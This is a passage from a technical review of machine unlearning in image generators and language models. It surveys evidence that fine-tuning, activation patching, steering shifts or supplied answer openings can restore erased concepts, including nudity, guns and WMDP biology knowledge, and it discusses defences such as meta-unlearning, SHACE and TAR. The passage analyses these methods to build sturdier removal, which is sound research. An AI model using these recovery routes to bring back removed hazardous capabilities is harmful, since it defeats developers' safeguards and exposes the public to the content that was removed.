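The third step needs care, because pictures of unrelated subjects may contain the erased one; a picture of a golf tee, for example, may well include a golf ball. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) handled this well in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. To test the removal of golf balls, they had GPT-4o list ten other subjects, from golf clubs and golf tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards, and write 50 prompts for each without mentioning golf balls. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, instructing it to leave golf balls out, and used a classifier to reject any picture that still had one.

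The CLIP score is a poor measure of whether the concept has returned. In the golf ball test, ESD lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.26. After fine-tuning on four subjects, it rose to 0.32, but the classifier found golf balls in only 34% of the pictures. For a prompt such as "golf ball on snowy terrain", a picture can get a fair CLIP score by showing snow, even without a golf ball.

### Golf balls, Van Gogh and celebrities

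George and colleagues fine-tuned each erased model on the ten subjects in turn, with eight passes over each set of 50 pictures. The table shows how often the classifier recognized the erased concept. MACE combines a direct edit of the cross-attention layers with LoRA training. SalUn finds the weights that matter most to the concept and retrains them, and Receler adds small eraser modules.

| Method | Golf ball, before and after fine-tuning | Van Gogh's style, before and after | Brad Pitt, before and after |
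|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 98% | 68% |
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 8% → 44% | 3% → 54% |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 31% → 53% | 4% → 24% |
| SalUn | 0% → 46% | 15% → 70% | – |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | – | 4% → 33% |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 13% | – |

The golf ball and Van Gogh figures come from 100 pictures each, so the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, and probably more because the pictures share 20 prompts. Receler's 4% is therefore indistinguishable from no recovery, but sampling error can't explain the results for ESD or SalUn. Another method, concept ablation, removed little to begin with. Before any fine-tuning, its model still produced golf balls in 63% of pictures and Van Gogh's style in 96%.

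These figures can't show whether training on golf clubs brings golf balls back faster than training on piano keyboards does, because the amount of training grew with each subject. George and colleagues also describe the order of the subjects inconsistently, once as starting with the most similar and once as starting with the least similar.

Suriyakumar and colleagues had found the same weakness in seven erasure methods in 2024. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities at once, then fine-tuned the model on other celebrities. In another, they erased automobiles, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on other objects.

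| Method | Erased celebrities recognized, before and after fine-tuning | Erased objects recognized, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

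The celebrity results are better evidence of recovery than the object results, because a model might learn something about automobiles from pictures of trucks but can't learn one actor's face from the faces of others. Some of the starting figures, most obviously SalUn's 83.1% for objects, are high enough to show that the initial removal had partly failed.

Very little fine-tuning can start to bring back an erased concept. In a smaller test with ten celebrities, faces that MACE had erased began to return after 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that recovery grew sharply when they used ESD to erase more concepts at once, but they saw no such effect with the other six methods.

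UCE held up best, possibly because it maps a celebrity's name directly to a general concept such as "a person" and changes only the cross-attention layers. The concepts it removed did not return after LoRA fine-tuning but returned slightly after fine-tuning of all the weights, so a tester who tried only LoRA would have called the removal perfect.

UCE did worse on Brad Pitt and Van Gogh's style, which George and colleagues' classifier recognized in 24% and 53% of pictures after fine-tuning. Results also vary between studies before any fine-tuning. UCE left golf balls in 1% of George and colleagues' pictures, but in 68.5% of those in Liu and Zhang's *Erased or Dormant?* (2025). The two groups used different classifiers and may have chosen different substitutes for "golf ball". A good published result for a method is therefore weak evidence about a particular release, so the developer has to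 test the model it intends to publish.

### Training on the erased concept itself

Liu and Zhang took models from which ESD or UCE had erased a concept and fine-tuned them on that concept. They used either DreamBooth with pictures of the concept or a reversed form of ESD's training, which pushes the noise prediction towards the concept. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which a standard classifier recognized the object.

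| Erased object | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball, erased with ESD | 93.3% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 95.3% |
| Average of ten objects, ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| Golf ball, erased with UCE | 93.3% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 90.5% |
| Average of ten objects, UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

They conclude that erasure only suppresses a concept, but the experiment can't establish this. DreamBooth fine-tuned the model on pictures of golf balls, which would teach the concept even to a model that had never seen one. Reversed ESD may have the same problem. The paper doesn't make clear whether the predictions that guide the training come from the erased model or the original, and if they come from the original, the erased model is learning the concept from it. The experiment lacks a control like the one Mandal and Gottwald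 used, a reference model retrained without the concept. With that control, they found that an erased digit was harder to restore than to learn for the first time.

Some of the scores look like new learning rather than recovery. On a CLIP-based measure of Van Gogh's style, the original model scored 0.189, the model erased with ESD scored 0.055, and the erased model scored 0.492 after DreamBooth fine-tuning. Recovery alone would be unlikely to more than double the original score, so the fine-tuning probably taught the model to imitate the sample paintings. In the model that had golf balls erased with UCE, DreamBooth instead lowered recognition from 68.5% to 15.0%, which can happen when fine-tuning distorts the pictures.

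In the experiment, a determined user could restore one erased object in less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Without a reference for comparison, though, it is unclear whether the erasure added to that time.

### Erased pictures without any fine-tuning

Without changing the weights, Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether models treated with one of nine erasure methods could still produce pictures of the erased concepts. They tested six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. For each picture of an erased concept, they ran the generating process backwards to find a seed from which the model would produce that picture. They found seeds that reproduced the pictures closely with all nine methods, and at least ten well-separated seeds for each picture in a sample.

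They also asked whether such seeds were unusual. For each seed they computed the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely seeds, and then the ratio

$$d=\frac{\text{distance from the seeds of erased pictures to random seeds}}{\text{distance from the seeds of ordinary photographs to random seeds}}$$

where "distance" is how far one set of likelihoods would have to shift to match the other. A ratio of 1 means that the model can reach erased pictures as easily as ordinary photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many models scored about the same as one with nothing erased. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that information about the concepts persists.

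This is weaker evidence than fine-tuning on filtered pictures. The tester has to supply the erased picture to find its seed, and a seed has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so the seed may carry much of the picture. Another test in the paper also suggests this. The researchers cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and found that the erased model could still roughly reproduce the result, though less accurately, even though it was very unlikely to have learned that arrangement in training. A model trained without churches might reproduce a church photograph as well, but the study didn't include one.

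A user also wouldn't come across these seeds by chance. In one of the paper's examples, the seeds of erased pictures had an average negative log-likelihood of about 24,400. Random seeds averaged 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91, so the recovered seeds were about twelve standard deviations from the random average. They were likely only compared with the seeds of ordinary photographs, which averaged 24,900. Someone who already has the picture also gains little by making the model repeat it. The failure in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* matters more for a release, because the user needs only an ordinary prompt and some luck.

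### Defences that rehearse the fine-tuning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate the downstream user during the unlearning. From the current weights $\theta$, their program takes a few training steps on pictures of the removed concept, $D_{FT}$, and arrives at weights $\theta'$. It then adjusts $\theta$, the weights that the developer will release, to minimize

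$$L_{\text{meta}}=-L(\theta';D_{FT})-\zeta\,[L(\theta';D_r)-L(\theta;D_r)]$$

where $D_r$ is the retain set and $\zeta$ a constant. The first term favours starting weights from which the simulated user learns little. The second favours weights from which the user's training damages related things that the model was supposed to keep. For small steps, this amounts to making the gradients on the two sets of pictures point in opposing directions, so that any step towards the removed concept makes the model worse at its neighbours. Developers can add this objective to most existing erasure methods.

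Gao and colleagues measured nudity as the share of pictures that a detector flagged, which was 97.2% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows this share for three of the six methods they tested, before and after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After training on the removed content | After training on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
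| ESD-u with meta-unlearning | 0.0% | 26.1% | 4.2% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 54.2% | 18.3% |
| SDD with meta-unlearning | 0.0% | 48.6% | 7.7% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 36.6% | 26.8% |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4% | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 142 pictures, so the gap between 34.5% and 26.1% is only 12 pictures and, taken alone, could be due to chance. But the meta-unlearned model scored lower in all 72 comparisons, across six methods, three sets of training pictures and four lengths of training. The effect is real, but it only delays someone who trains on the removed content, sometimes briefly. Meta-unlearning helps more against harmless fine-tuning, although part of that advantage comes from a better score before fine-tuning starts.

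The damage to related concepts also fades with further training. After a single step of training on the removed content, a model treated with UCE and meta-unlearning responded to the prompt "woman" with a picture that had no human features. The human figures improved over the next eleven steps, but their quality stayed low.

Gao and colleagues erased SpongeBob, Snoopy and two painters' styles from the larger model SDXL. In their sample pictures, each erased character or style stays out after 100 steps of training on it. They give no scores for these tests, and the nudity results are a reason to test longer training runs.

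ResAlign is a later method on the same principle, by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. It does not follow the simulated user step by step. Instead it treats the fine-tuned model as the solution to a single problem,

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\phi}\; L_{FT}(\phi)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \phi-\theta\rVert^2$$

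in which the user lowers the fine-tuning loss $L_{FT}$ without moving far from the released weights. The constant $\gamma$ sets how far. This lets the developer calculate how a change in $\theta$ would alter $\theta'$ without storing the whole training run. ResAlign also varies the simulated recipe so that the protection doesn't depend on one set of choices.

A trial fine-tuning run may still miss the training setup that a user picks. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method designed to slow relearning by plain gradient descent. When the researchers retrained Stable Diffusion on the removed concepts with Adam, a much more common optimizer, the method was about as vulnerable as competing methods.

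### SHACE and the stable attention heads

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that some attention heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion. When a model with an erased concept is fine-tuned, these heads end up with outputs closer to the original model's than other heads do. An erasure stored in them is therefore likely to be reversed. The paper's method, SHACE (stable-head-aware concept erasure), is the newest defence. It leaves these heads unchanged and puts the erasure in the rest of the network.

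To find the stable heads, the researchers fine-tuned the original model with DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers. For each head they took the eight main directions in which its output varies, as the columns of a matrix $U_0$ before fine-tuning and $U$ after it, and computed

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\lVert U_0^{\top}U\rVert_F^2}{8}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the product. The result is 1 if the new directions span the same space as the old ones and 0 if they are all at right angles to the old ones. A head's final score also depends on how steady the strength of its output remains. SHACE freezes the 30 best heads and then trains much as ESD does, with some refinements in how it represents the concept.

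In the main test, Li, Xiong and colleagues erased a concept and then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on four photographs of a particular dog. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced the concept, both for ordinary prompts and for adversarial ones, which a program had optimized to produce it. The "after" figure is the highest share among the results for three fine-tuning methods, DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion.

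| Erased concept | Method | Ordinary prompts, before and after | Adversarial prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2% → 10% | 16% → 28% |
| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 2% → 6% | 28% → 30% |
| Van Gogh's style | ResAlign | 8% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
| Van Gogh's style | SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 20% |
| Guns | ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 60% |
| Guns | UCE | 8% → 14% | 36% → 56% |
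| Guns | ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| Guns | SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 22% |

Most of these scores are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each test used 50 prompts, in which case a gap of 4 points is two pictures. On Van Gogh's style, SHACE is no better than UCE with ordinary prompts and hardly better than ResAlign with adversarial ones. Its clear gain is on guns with adversarial prompts. On nudity with adversarial prompts, SHACE also scored lower than ResAlign after fine-tuning (32% against 40% at worst), but fine-tuning had raised SHACE's score by 18 points and ResAlign's by only 2.

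After SHACE, the model still learned the new dog as well as an untreated model did, and its general picture quality was similar to that of models treated with the other methods.

It is less certain that the heads' stability explains the gain. With no heads frozen, the share of ordinary prompts that produced guns rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. It rose to 6% with the 30 most stable heads frozen, and to 4% with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable frozen. Freezing any 30 heads therefore seems to give most of the protection against ordinary prompts. Freezing the most stable heads worked better against adversarial prompts, 16% of which produced guns after fine-tuning, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. However, most of that gap existed before fine-tuning.

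Li, Xiong and colleagues had chosen the heads using the same three fine-tuning methods as in the test, with dogs among the subjects, so they also tried two other methods, BOFT and LoHa, and two other subjects, a person and a vase. Guns appeared for 4% of ordinary prompts in each of the four cases. When DreamBooth was extended to 600 steps, guns appeared for 8%.

All of this fine-tuning was mild. The main recipe used four photographs of one subject, whereas George and colleagues trained their models on 500 pictures, eight times each, including some very close to the erased concept. Nobody has reported how well SHACE's removal of Van Gogh holds up after training on a few hundred Impressionist landscapes, as an ordinary user might do. The tests also covered no model newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and a developer would have to find the stable heads again for any other model. Li, Xiong and colleagues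 acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other weight-editing methods can guarantee that a concept stays erased if a user trains on it directly.

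## Why fine-tuning brings removed material back

Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities brought back Jennifer Aniston's face, and fine-tuning on some historical dates brought back other removed dates. This is probably because most unlearning blocks a model's access to stored material without removing it.

A toy model makes the difference clear. Suppose a model stores two facts as numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and multiplies both by a shared number $g$ before it outputs them. The original model has $g=1$. A developer who sets $g$ to 0 makes both outputs zero, but both facts are still stored. A downstream user then fine-tunes $g$ on the first fact alone, with the loss

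$$\tfrac12(g\,a_1-y_1)^2,\qquad y_1=a_1$$

The slope is $g-1$, so with a step size of 0.5, each step halves the distance between $g$ and 1. After five steps, $g$ is 0.97 and the second fact is back to 97% of its original strength, although the user never trained on it. If the developer had set $a_2$ itself to zero, no value of $g$ would have brought the second fact back.

Real networks have no single number like $g$. Researchers have looked for whatever plays its part, first in networks small enough to read.

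### Small networks with readable codes

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. The network takes a list of true-or-false values and determines whether at least one of several clauses holds. A clause might be "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and it stands in for a concept such as a face or a book. After training, a person can find each clause in the first layer as a group of large weights that connect the clause's inputs to the same neuron.

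Kodama and colleagues removed a clause in three ways: gradient ascent, the task vector method, and distillation. The task vector method trains the network further on the clause, records how the weights move, and shifts the original weights the opposite way. Distillation trains a student network to copy the original on data that leave the clause out. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 passes and noted when it again recognized 80% of the clause's examples.

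| Removal method | Change in the clause's code | Median passes to recovery, training on the clause | Median passes to recovery, training on other clauses | Runs that recovered from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 37 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | – | 0% |

The change is measured as cosine distance, which is 0 if the pattern of weights points the same way as before and 1 if it is at right angles. After gradient ascent, the code was practically the same as in the original by this measure, but cosine distance ignores size, so a code that had only become weaker would also score 0. The distilled network is the closest here to a retrained reference. Training it on other clauses never taught it the missing one, so new learning probably doesn't explain the recoveries in the other two rows.

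Kodama and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had restored the clause by accident, by disturbing weights that the removal had barely moved. They split each movement of the weights during fine-tuning into a part along the line of the original removal and a part at right angles to it. After task-vector removal, between 91% and 100% of the movement, on average, lay along that line. For clauses with four inputs, the figure for a random direction would be about 42%. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further away, but the clause returned in most runs, which suggests that they moved back.

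Symmetry may explain part of the high score. The four inputs of a clause play the same role, so almost any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together. The experiment is good evidence that a code can survive removal intact, but weaker evidence about what restores it.

### Where the block sits in a language model

Nobody can read a language model's codes directly, so researchers compare its hidden representations before and after unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a model on the dataset's invented authors in one language, removed two authors in the same or another language, and asked about them in all five languages. Their main removal method is suppression by design, since it trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer, but gradient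 ascent and NPO gave similar patterns.

A model that had learned about the authors in Turkish scored only 11% when asked about them in English, yet removing them in English cut its Turkish score from 99% to about 44%. This is hard to explain if unlearning deletes facts one language at a time. Questions in different languages seem to lead to a common internal representation, and the removal interfered with the processing that follows it. The unlearned model's representations stayed close to those from before the removal in the early and middle layers, and diverged mainly in the late layers, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words.

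Xiang and colleagues then reversed much of the removal without any training. They removed knowledge of some other authors from a copy of the model, measured the average shift this caused in each layer, and subtracted that shift from the unlearned model while it answered questions about the original two authors. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Random shifts of the same size recovered much less. The 50% and 90% figures are best cases because the researchers tuned the shift's strength on the same questions they scored. But a shift computed from other people's records contains no facts about these two authors, so the answers must have come from the weights.

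The block also involves layers before the late ones. In a different analysis of the same models, the representations of Chinese questions before and after unlearning differed as early as layer 10. The location also depends on the method. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) examined the RMU version of Zephyr, in which the developers had changed only layers 6 to 8, so anything stored in the other layers survived.

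Sharma and Trivedi ran the original Zephyr and the unlearned one on the same question, copied the original's representation at one layer into the unlearned model, and then ran the remaining layers. Copying at layer 6 returned accuracy on 100 WMDP biology questions to the original level, even though two of the three edited layers still ran afterwards. With ELM, another removal method, recovery was gradual and required replacing almost all the edited layers. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO that changes the whole network, accuracy reached the original level at layers 11 to 13.

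The unlearned model's later layers can therefore still use the knowledge when it reaches them. But the copied representation may itself contain the answer, so this doesn't show whether the unlearned model still holds the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi tested this with a correction computed from the unlearned model alone, which closed part of the gap. The unlearned model therefore retained some of the knowledge, but less than the full recovery at layer 6 suggests.

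A block can also weaken the link between a question and its answer. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word of a question matters by deleting it and recording how far the probability of the answer fell. One question was about the pay rise that health workers in Scotland had accepted. Before unlearning, the model's answer was 6.5% and depended on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". Afterwards, the answer was 7% and no longer depended on those words. Across six removal methods, models still relied on the right words for 70% of the news questions they could answer and 35% of those they had apparently forgotten.

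Adding an instruction to focus on the important words brought back many of the lost answers without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations of words for each question, so a few of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. The difference in focus was also much smaller on the multiple-choice WMDP questions, at 24% against 18%.

### The geometry of forgetting and recovery

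Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why ordinary training lifts the block so quickly, based on how a model's representations vary from one text to another.

Xiao and colleagues ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, which together define a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction $v_1$ in which the points are most spread out, then the direction $v_2$ at right angles to it with the next largest spread, and so on. The variance $\sigma_k^2$ measures the spread along $v_k$. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variance, and thousands of minor ones shared the rest. Xiao and colleagues interpret the dominant directions as carrying what many texts have in common, such as topic and grammar, and the minor ones as carrying details particular to one text.

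Let $h_o$ be a representation in the original model, $h_u$ the same one after unlearning, and $h_r$ the same one after fine-tuning. For each direction, Xiao and colleagues compute

$$\text{change ratio}_k=\frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_j\rangle|},\qquad \text{recovery ratio}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

The angle brackets give the distance moved along a direction. The change ratio is the share of the total movement that was along $v_k$. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the movement along $v_k$ that fine-tuning undid. If unlearning moved a representation from 10 to 2 along $v_k$ and fine-tuning moved it back to 9.2, the recovery ratio is 7.2/8 = 0.9.

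Unlearning moved the representations mostly along the dominant directions, and fine-tuning often undid more than 90% of that movement. It undid much less of the movement along the minor directions. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and for forget sets at least a quarter of the original size.

This fits the toy model. The details of a particular fact would lie mainly along minor directions, which the unlearning barely changed, while the dominant directions would correspond to $g$. Restoring the dominant directions for some facts therefore also restores them for the others.

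Xiao and colleagues also derive the pattern mathematically. Training moves a representation furthest along the directions in which the examples vary most, so the typical movement during unlearning is proportional to $\sigma_k$. Fine-tuning on similar text follows the same directions. Each step closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap, and the fraction is larger where the variance is larger. After $T$ steps,

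$$\text{recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Take a dominant direction with $c\sigma^2=1$ and a minor one with a hundredth of the variance.

| Steps of fine-tuning | Dominant direction restored | Minor direction restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 50 | 100% | 39% |
| 500 | 100% | 99% |

The minor direction has a hundredth of the variance, and it also moved only a tenth as far during unlearning. If the dominant gap was 10 units and the minor gap 1 unit, five fine-tuning steps reduce them to about 0.07 and 0.95. This reverses nearly all the visible forgetting, and what remains is mostly in the minor direction, which unlearning changed least.

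The formula says that enough training will eventually restore the minor directions too. Xiao and colleagues add an argument for why it may not. Training averages over a batch of $B$ examples, and only what the examples share survives the averaging. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance along a direction is common to texts on the same subject, the ratio of signal to noise is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

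With 16 examples, this is 12 for $\rho=0.9$ and 0.4 for $\rho=0.01$. Training on related text would push the model clearly along the dominant directions and add mostly noise along the minor ones.

The derivation uses a linear approximation, in which small changes in the weights produce proportional changes in the representations. It also assumes that a training step on one text shifts the representation of every other text in about the same way. If that were exactly true, selective unlearning would be impossible, because every step would shift the retain set's representations as far as the forget set's. Xiao and colleagues say the approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and that the conclusions still hold under moderate departures from it. The formula is better suited to ranking which directions come back first than to predicting the number of steps.

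The recovery ratios are also bound to be noisy along minor directions, because they divide by the movement during unlearning, which is tiny there. An intervention by Xiao and colleagues provides better evidence. They built a removal method that avoids the dominant directions, and it withstood fine-tuning better than versions that avoided the same number of other directions.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form

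The formula applies only if the fine-tuning text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. Researchers disagree about which texts meet this condition. Hu, Fu and colleagues recovered Harry Potter passages by fine-tuning on general facts about the characters, and suspected that this worked because the topic was related.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a benchmark, BLUR, which supplies fine-tuning text at three levels of relevance. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the character, the next describes wizards and magic, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. For a model that has unlearned 200 famous people, the most relevant text is about films and celebrities, and the next is about car brands. The scores below measure how much of the original model's answer the tested model reproduces,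 counting the words that appear in the same order in both answers.

| What the model unlearned | After unlearning | After the closest text | After the next closest | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

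Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text about a related topic recovers more of the removed material. The Harry Potter results support this conclusion. In the other two sets of results, however, text about car brands recovered about as much as text about celebrities, which topic can't easily explain.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes BLUR's ranking of the texts to unequal amounts of training. BLUR trained for one pass over each text, so longer texts got more steps. It also scored each model only at the end of that pass, so it could have missed the model's highest score. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every text the same number of steps and took the highest score for each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other two.

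They argue that removed material comes back because of shared sentence form, and they tested this on TOFU. They removed ten of its invented authors from a Llama-2 chat model, then asked for the authors' names with questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City" (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti). They fine-tuned the model on one of two sets. The topic set has other questions about the same ten people, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The form set has questions that ask for full names in the same style as the test, but they are about authors the model was never meant to forget.

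To measure likeness of form, they count the single-character edits $d$ that turn one string into the other:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Changing "Born in Rome" to "Born in Oslo" takes 4 edits out of 12 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.67. The form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the topic set had 0.23. Two measures based on grammar also ranked the form set as more similar.

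In one series of runs, fine-tuning on the form set recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. Fine-tuning on the topic set recovered none in 47 steps, even though that set contains the names. A reference model trained without the ten authors produced none of the names after fine-tuning on either set, so the names recovered with the form set came from the weights. The scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten test questions, but a difference of eight names out of ten is still large.

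The researchers also found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the way answers begin. TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and gradient ascent made these phrases unlikely much faster than the names that follow them. When the researchers supplied the opening phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. Any text that restores the opening therefore undoes most of the suppression.

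### What each explanation leaves out

Sentence form does not explain why the filler worked. Mock Latin shares no sentence structure with questions about Hogwarts, but its similarity score is 0.18, compared with 0.19 for the Harry Potter text. Both scores are probably about what any two unrelated strings would get. If filler does as well as everything else, the simplest explanation is that almost any training helps recovery a little, perhaps because it repairs general damage from gradient ascent.

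The two question sets in the TOFU test also differ in both form and task. Questions in the form set ask for the same kind of fact as the test, a name given a date and place of birth, while those in the topic set give the name and ask for other facts. A model may need training in that kind of recall, whatever the wording. A fairer comparison would include questions that ask for other authors' names in quite different sentences.

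A second experiment used ten questions about Harry Potter, such as when his birthday is. Fine-tuning on text about the character had little effect, even though the text answered or partly answered five of the questions. Fine-tuning on questions in the same form about other fiction ("What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?") restored high scores, sometimes higher than the original model's. Fine-tuning can't recover more knowledge than the original model had, so the extra points suggest that the training also taught the model to answer questions neatly, which would earn higher scores from the GPT-4o judge.

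In a third test, the researchers kept the sentences of a removed scientific article but replaced the informative words with nonsense. Fine-tuning on this text brought back almost all the answers, more than text that imitated the test questions did. This is the best evidence that the form of the text helps bring removed material back, although the altered text still named the article's subject and the test had only five questions.

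Topic can't explain the car brands or why questions about one author failed to bring back his name. BLUR doesn't test relearning on TOFU, where the evidence for form is clearest, because its creators found it hard to grade relevance among invented facts.

The geometric account may be consistent with both views. Xiao and colleagues expect the dominant directions to carry topic and grammar together, and whichever varies least within a forget set should matter most. TOFU's questions about names are all phrased alike, so grammar would matter most there. Fan discussions of Harry Potter share a subject but vary in phrasing, so topic would matter most. Neither side has tested this, but it would explain why each finds support in its own data.

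### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning on uniformly worded questions makes the model block a phrase, varying the wording should make it suppress the name instead. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* therefore uses GPT-4o to rewrite each question in a different style before unlearning, and discards versions that change the meaning or are too similar to one another. The question about Al-Kuwaiti, for example, becomes a chatty remark about someone born in Kuwait City, followed by a request for the name. The rewriting leaves the answers unchanged and lowers the similarity between the forget set and the form set from 0.45 to 0.22.

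After 50 or more steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, the form set no longer brought back any names. The success rate of supplying the opening phrase fell from about 90% to 30% after 25 steps of unlearning, and later to zero. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to keep. Its answers about retained authors had a word overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, wrote paraphrases that worked almost as well as GPT-4o's.

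Developers can add the remedy to most methods with few extra resources. But the fine-tuning in this test used questions in the old style, which the paraphrases had moved away from. Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes on some of the removed facts, would be harder to pass. An overlap of 0.41 also means the model had still lost much of its knowledge of people it was meant to remember.

### What to expect from an innocent user

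Suppose a museum fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few hundred questions such as "What is the full name of the painter born in Delft in 1632?" The developer had earlier used questions of the same form to remove information about some private individuals. If the sentence-form account is right, the museum could well bring their names back, even though its data mention none of them and a filter for sensitive topics would not flag anything. If the topic account is right, the museum's fine-tuning is fairly safe, and the risk comes from training on text about the same people or their field.

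The geometric account predicts that any recovery will happen early. Training on a few hundred questions provides more than enough steps to restore the dominant directions, and a smaller step size only delays this. Stopping training early is therefore poor protection. Using LoRA may not help either. In the TOFU experiments, LoRA brought the names back faster than full fine-tuning, but its step size was 50 times as large, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of LoRA itself.

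Accidental recovery should still be slower and less certain than deliberate recovery. In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, recovering a clause removed by gradient ascent took about five times as many passes when training on other clauses as when training on the removed one, and more than half the runs on other clauses never recovered it. Most innocent users may restore nothing, but popular models have thousands of derivatives. If one in a hundred restored a removed name, about 100 of every 10,000 derivatives would contain it. The museum would have no reason to ask its model about a stranger, so it would probably never find out if its model had restored the name.

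## Make removal after training harder to undo

When a language model has already learned the material, its developer can try to remove that material so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore it. Most methods for doing this change only the training objective and take much less compute than training a new model. Distillation after unlearning takes far more compute because it rebuilds part or all of the network.

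### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Like meta-unlearning for image generators, it simulates the downstream user's fine-tuning while the developer still controls the weights. The developer:

1. removes the material with an ordinary method, which need not withstand fine-tuning;
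2. fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, on data drawn from one of several sources;
3. measures how well the copy now predicts the removed text, and works out which change to its weights would spoil those predictions;
4. makes that change to the original weights, along with a correction that protects the retain set;
5. discards the copy and starts again from the second step, 750 times in the main experiment.

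The quantity to minimize is

$$\lambda_{T}\,E_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{T}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

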